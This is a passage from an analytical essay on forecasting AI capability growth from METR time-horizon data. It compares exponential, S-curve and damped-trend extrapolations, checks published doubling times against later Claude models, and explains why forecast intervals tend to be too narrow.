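| 95% interval | 10 to 62 hours | 1.3 to 630 hours |
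| Central date for a 167-hour horizon | January 2028 | December 2027 |

The central forecasts almost agree, but the fixed-line interval spans a factor of 6 and the random-walk interval a factor of about 500. The random-walk interval is certainly too wide. Four of the five gaps between models are shorter than four months, so much of the apparent shock in each is measurement error, which the calculation treats as permanent. The fixed-line interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that no breakthrough has a lasting effect. A model with both measurement error and lasting shocks would be more realistic, but six points are too few to separate the two.

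### Evidence from 53 technologies

One way around this problem is to learn from other technologies how forecasts usually fail. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied the random walk with drift to the log costs of products ranging from transistors to beer. At each past date, they estimated the drift and the noise using only the previous six years of data, then forecast every later year on record. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies at horizons of up to 20 years.

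Six yearly values contain only five changes, so σ is uncertain too. If m is the number of changes, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated σ², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

With six values, m is 5 and the first factor is 2. With five values, the factor is 3, and with four, the expected squared error is infinite. Farmer and Lafond also replaced the normal distribution with Student's t to account for estimating σ from few changes.

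The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted for independent shocks. Good years tended to follow good years, and adding this autocorrelation to the model made the predicted errors match the observed ones. The individual series were too short to estimate the autocorrelation separately, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all of them and tuned it to match the observed errors. Longer data windows also gave better forecasts, up to 16 changes, the longest window they compared in detail.

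This is much better evidence than a close fit to past data, but the test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. The study began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last. Even among the remaining 53, progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although the bias was not significant up to 11 years ahead.

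Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by about 57% a year, and a typical yearly shock multiplied or divided the cost by 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons in the worked series grow about twice as fast as sequencing costs fell. If their lasting shocks were the same size as those in sequencing costs, the 95% interval for November 2026 would run from about 4 to 190 hours. Using σ from sequencing costs is crude, since a benchmark result is not a price, but it is probably better than estimating σ from six noisy horizons.

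A second forecasting method provides only a limited check on the first. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time alone (Moore's law) with forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law). In most cases, both forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. An AI forecast based on computing power could agree with one based on release dates and still be wrong, because an unexpected change in progress would make both inaccurate.

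### Four curves through the same attempts

Every calculation so far assumes exponential growth. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested how much depends on that by refitting METR's current data with a Bayesian model. The model estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together, and it allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Ability then follows one of four curves over time:

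- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon;
- a quadratic, which means that growth speeds up;
- a power law, which can bend either way;
- an S-curve with a ceiling.

All four curves fitted about equally well, judged by how well they predicted left-out observations and how closely their predicted success rates matched real ones, but their forecasts differed widely. The table gives the mean date at which each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

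| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

For the 125-year horizon, the intervals for the straight line and the quadratic overlap by only about nine months. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. A forecaster who gave all four curves equal weight would put the chance of never reaching 125 years at close to a quarter. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimate of that date stayed where the prior had put it, so the data contained almost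 no information about it.

Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human time for each task as known exactly. The analysis also did not test other priors, and Moss calls the choice of a quadratic somewhat arbitrary. The power-law fit favoured growth faster than exponential over slower growth, but only within that family of curves.

METR staff replied in the comments, and one pointed out that METR has data back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data, and the four scores came even closer together. However, the older models added a bend that no single smooth curve fit well.

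The replies did more damage to Moss's separate claim that METR overstates horizons at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten. Moss had argued that METR reported horizons for tasks of typical difficulty for their length, rather than for randomly chosen tasks of that length. METR staff answered that their method is closer to the random-task definition, and Moss conceded that the original description was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's figures. The statistician suggested that Moss's model counts errors in estimated task times as real differences in difficulty.

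The choice of definition affects forecast dates less than the choice of curve does, but more than Moss suggests. Moss puts the effect at about a year at most. In the published tables, switching definitions delays the 80% forecasts by about a year under the quadratic and the power law, but by 20 months under the straight line.

Forecasts of the time horizon also extrapolate a second curve, which relates task length to difficulty. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, and 125 years of work is at least 8,000 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth seen so far, but they see no a priori reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with the logarithm of human time on tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty levelled off beyond 30 hours, steady gains in ability would raise the time horizon very quickly, whereas the horizon's growth would slow if difficulty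 rose more steeply. Measuring this part of the curve would require building and timing longer tasks.

### An S-curve and the models that followed

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models on METR's older suite, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

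The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison is strongly biased towards the S-curve, because the S-curve has three adjustable parameters instead of two and because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in logarithms. Measured in minutes, a twofold error in GPT-4's 5.4 minutes counts for less than a 5% error in GPT-5's 138. The early models, which provide most of the evidence for exponential growth, therefore hardly affect the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

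This kind of S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which allows a rough estimate of the ceiling. The fit's typical error was about 5 minutes, and o3 and GPT-5, released on either side of the June 2025 inflection point, had horizons of 94 and 138 minutes. The ceiling must therefore have been around three to five hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the dataset and scored 289 minutes on the same suite, close to or above that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with almost 12 hours on the newer suite.

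Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of forecasts that predicted a plateau too early, ahead of official forecasts that solar installation was about to level off. The essay accepts that exponential growth ends eventually. Its list can't show how often plateau forecasts fail, because it leaves out the successful ones. The tests on 53 technologies are more useful here. In those tests, trends usually continued, though a little more slowly than expected.

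The later models count against the single S-curve, but much less against the paper's main model. That model multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Ge and colleagues put the inflection points at November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They also prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing until the last inflection point has passed. New breakthroughs could therefore produce what looks like a single exponential, but growth would stop if the breakthroughs stopped. The proof uses a simpler, less flexible version of the model than the one they fitted. In that simpler version, the growth rate falls as each component levels off, whereas METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024.

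The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, so results from early 2026 cannot show which is more accurate. By then the strongest models were becoming too capable for METR's suite to measure well. However, METR's November update still found exponential growth in some capabilities, which is evidence against a general plateau so far.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. A conference version has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The analysis supports the cautious aim better than it supports the title, because finding another curve that fits equally well does not rule out an exponential.

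### Forecasts checked against later models

The simplest way to test a published growth rate is to use it to predict a later model's result from an earlier one's. The rates below come from METR's original paper and its January 2026 release.

| Starting model | Model predicted | Doubling time (days) | Forecast (minutes) | Measured (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, older suite | Claude Opus 4.5 | 207 (since 2019) | 140 | 289 |
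| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, older suite | Claude Opus 4.5 | 143 (since 2024) | 210 | 289 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, current suite | Claude Opus 4.6 | 196 (since 2019) | 414 | 719 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, current suite | Claude Opus 4.6 | 131 (since 2023) | 471 | 719 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, current suite | Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 (since 2024) | 566 | 719 |

All five forecasts were too low, and in both cases the faster, more recent rate came closer. However, the table contains only two outcomes, and measurement error could explain either miss. On the older suite, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes both forecasts for that model. The starting value in the forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. METR's interval for it on the current suite runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the 196-day rate alone gives forecasts from 220 to 940 minutes.

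The starting value of 320 minutes, unlike the measured 719, also predates METR's March correction. Correcting it would probably make the miss larger. Leaving out METR's public tasks would make the miss smaller, because the measured value would fall to 431 minutes, between the forecasts at the two slower rates. One new model after 73 days is therefore not enough to tell whether 89 or 196 days is the better doubling time.

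A regression forecast with an interval does reasonably well. The least-squares line through the worked series predicts 400 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 185 to 868, and the measured value falls inside that interval. This is not very informative, because the interval is wide enough to include a result below Claude Opus 4.5's.

Ho and colleagues backtested their capability index by fitting a line to the frontier models available at the start of September 2024. The line slightly underestimated frontier scores over the following year. They chose that date because it came just before the first reasoning models, which were responsible for every later advance in their frontier series. This makes it a hard test of a straight line, so the small error is encouraging. But the test covers only one year, and nobody would have known in advance that a change was coming.

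Their much more ambitious forecast for October 2028 adds three years of growth at 0.55 units a year and converts the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper end of that interval is 11.5 times the lower end. Uncertainty in the slope alone would produce a factor of about 11 over three years, so the interval leaves almost no room for a change in the trend or for errors in the conversion. Their conversion formula gives results in minutes, and the 17 weeks appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, which would equal about 71 working weeks of 40 hours.

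The rule for selecting models can shape a forecast. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends METR's 80% horizons to the end of 2030 by fitting a line to the logarithms of the horizons for ten models, chosen because their names contain "gpt". This rule has the advantage of not depending on the scores, but it includes four versions of GPT-4 and excludes OpenAI's o1 and o3, whose names lack those letters. The data span 6.8 years, and the projection reaches 5.1 years beyond them. If progress follows a random walk with drift, the forecast's standard error at the end of 2030 is about three times the size of a typical yearly shock.

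Few AI forecasts have been resolved and scored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this shortage among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check whether events given a 90% chance happen about nine times in ten. The RAND report, which by its own account was drafted mainly by language models, recommends using forecasts to prepare for a range of scenarios instead of planning around a single date.

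### Damped trends and narrow intervals

Forecasters in business and economics often assume that growth will gradually slow. A damped trend multiplies each period's expected growth by a fixed number φ between 0 and 1:

forecast = latest value + b(φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

Here b is the current growth per period, and with φ = 1 the formula is an ordinary straight line. The forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis organised from the 1980s onwards compared methods on large collections of series, many of them short and yearly. Simple methods generally did about as well as complicated ones. Damped trends were among the most reliable, partly because they don't extend a temporary burst of growth indefinitely, as a straight line does.

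The table applies yearly damping to the logarithms of the worked series, starting from Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of 151 days.

| Years ahead | No damping | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 hours | 24 hours | 20 hours |
| 3 | 800 hours | 310 hours | 140 hours |
| 5 | 22,700 hours | 2,500 hours | 480 hours |

The forecasts differ by less than the error in a typical measurement after one year, but by a factor of nearly 50 after five. A new result in the first year would therefore do little to show how much damping is right, even though the amount of damping largely determines the long-range forecast.

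Damping would have made every forecast in the METR backtest worse, because growth was faster than even the undamped lines predicted. The competitions used mostly business, economic and population data, and few of those series grew nearly this fast. There is no strong case for making a damped trend the main forecast for AI, but it is sensible to show one beside an exponential, particularly for dates several years away.

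Published forecast intervals tend to be too narrow, whichever curve is used. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies that found this when forecasters calculated intervals from the scatter of past data around a fitted curve. Because the curve was fitted to those points, it passes closer to them than to future ones.

A simple prediction band can be much too narrow when the series is short. Suppose six evenly spaced points scatter normally around a straight line, and an analyst draws a "95%" band 1.96 estimated standard deviations either side of the fitted line. The band will contain the next value only 78% of the time, and the value five steps ahead only 60%. Using the full prediction variance formula and Student's t distribution corrects this, but only if the trend is linear and the errors are independent.

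### What a forecast should state

A reader needs at least four facts to judge a capability forecast: which data it uses, which curve it extends, how it assumes errors behave, and which version of the test it refers to. For the worked series, a forecast made in November 2025 could read:

"We expect a leading model to have a 50% time horizon of about 25 hours in November 2026, with a 95% interval of 10 to 62 hours. We used six models released between March 2023 and November 2025, selected from a longer list. We assumed exponential growth with independent errors around a fixed line. If shocks are permanent, the interval could be as wide as 1 to 630 hours. All values refer to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, before the March 2026 correction."

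The last sentence would have to be a later addition, since both the version and its correction came after November 2025. Forecasters cannot foresee such changes, but they can say in advance how they will handle them. For instance, they could plan to rescore the old models on the new test and recalculate the forecast with the same method.

Forecasters should also check that the test can measure the outcome. The central forecast of 25 hours is above METR's 16-hour limit. A result of 8 hours would show that the forecast was too high, but a result of 25 or 60 hours could not confirm it.
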